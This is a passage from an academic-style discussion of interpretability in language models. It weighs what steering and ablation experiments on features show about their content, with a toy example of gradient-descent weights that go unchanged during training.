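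Pointer-like features are also a problem for theories that base content on triggers alone. A copying feature is active on repeated sequences of any words, so it may not be about any kind of thing in the world. It is more like the word "and" than the word "red", since Brandom explains the meaning of "and" by inferences between sentences alone. So how much triggers and effects each contribute to a feature's content may depend on the feature's function as well as its layer.

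Varying effects also make the objection from holism harder to answer. One reply was that researchers can compare a feature's role at two checkpoints by comparing its effects on each token's probability. If those effects depend on context, researchers have to compare them in the same contexts at both checkpoints. An average over contexts could stay the same even if the effects in particular contexts had changed completely.

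### Effects outside the model's normal range

Steering can push a model into states that no ordinary text would produce, so a strong push may show how the model breaks down rather than what the feature normally does. Arad and colleagues' "hair" feature worked well at moderate strength, but at high strength it made the model write "hair" over and over. Guo and colleagues' gradient predictions were accurate for small pushes. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the predictions were wrong by more than half their size in most cases.

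Even a small push can leave the normal range. In the toy case, suppose the model learned its formula by gradient descent on texts where x₂ is always zero. If we use half the squared error as the loss, the threshold unit's learning rule applies here too, and the weight on x₂ never changes:

Δw₂ = η(y − ŷ)x₂ = 0

If w₂ started at 5, it stays at 5. A push along x₂ then changes the output, but this effect played no part in any output during training, so it did not help lower the loss. Weight decay would shrink w₂ towards zero, though many small weights of this kind could remain in a large network.

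Calculating the gradient doesn't solve this problem, because it correctly predicts what the push will do but doesn't show whether training selected that effect. If a feature's content depends on the effects that training selected, as the theories of function suggest, an effect that appears only under steering is weak evidence about content. Such an effect may still matter a great deal to a researcher who wants to control the model.

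Ablation is usually a better guide because it removes something that was contributing to the model's processing. But it can also produce an unusual state. If we switch off the lighthouse feature in the middle of a story about a lighthouse keeper, the features for towers, lamps and rocks stay active, and this combination may never have occurred in training. Researchers could check how far an edited state is from the states that real texts produce, and give less weight to results from distant states.

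Ablation also shows only that a feature influenced the output, not that the model used it as a premise. High agreement between triggers and effects doesn't show this either. A feature that is active on "hair" and makes "hair" a more likely output has matching triggers and effects, but it may only be repeating a word. The war feature's triggers and effects differ, and the step between them is a good one if the next word after "trade" really is "war". To judge such a step, researchers need to know whether it makes the model's predictions better or worse. Hoang and colleagues' joint ablations provide some of this evidence, since removing the selected features made correct answers wrong, but they tested groups of features, not individual steps.
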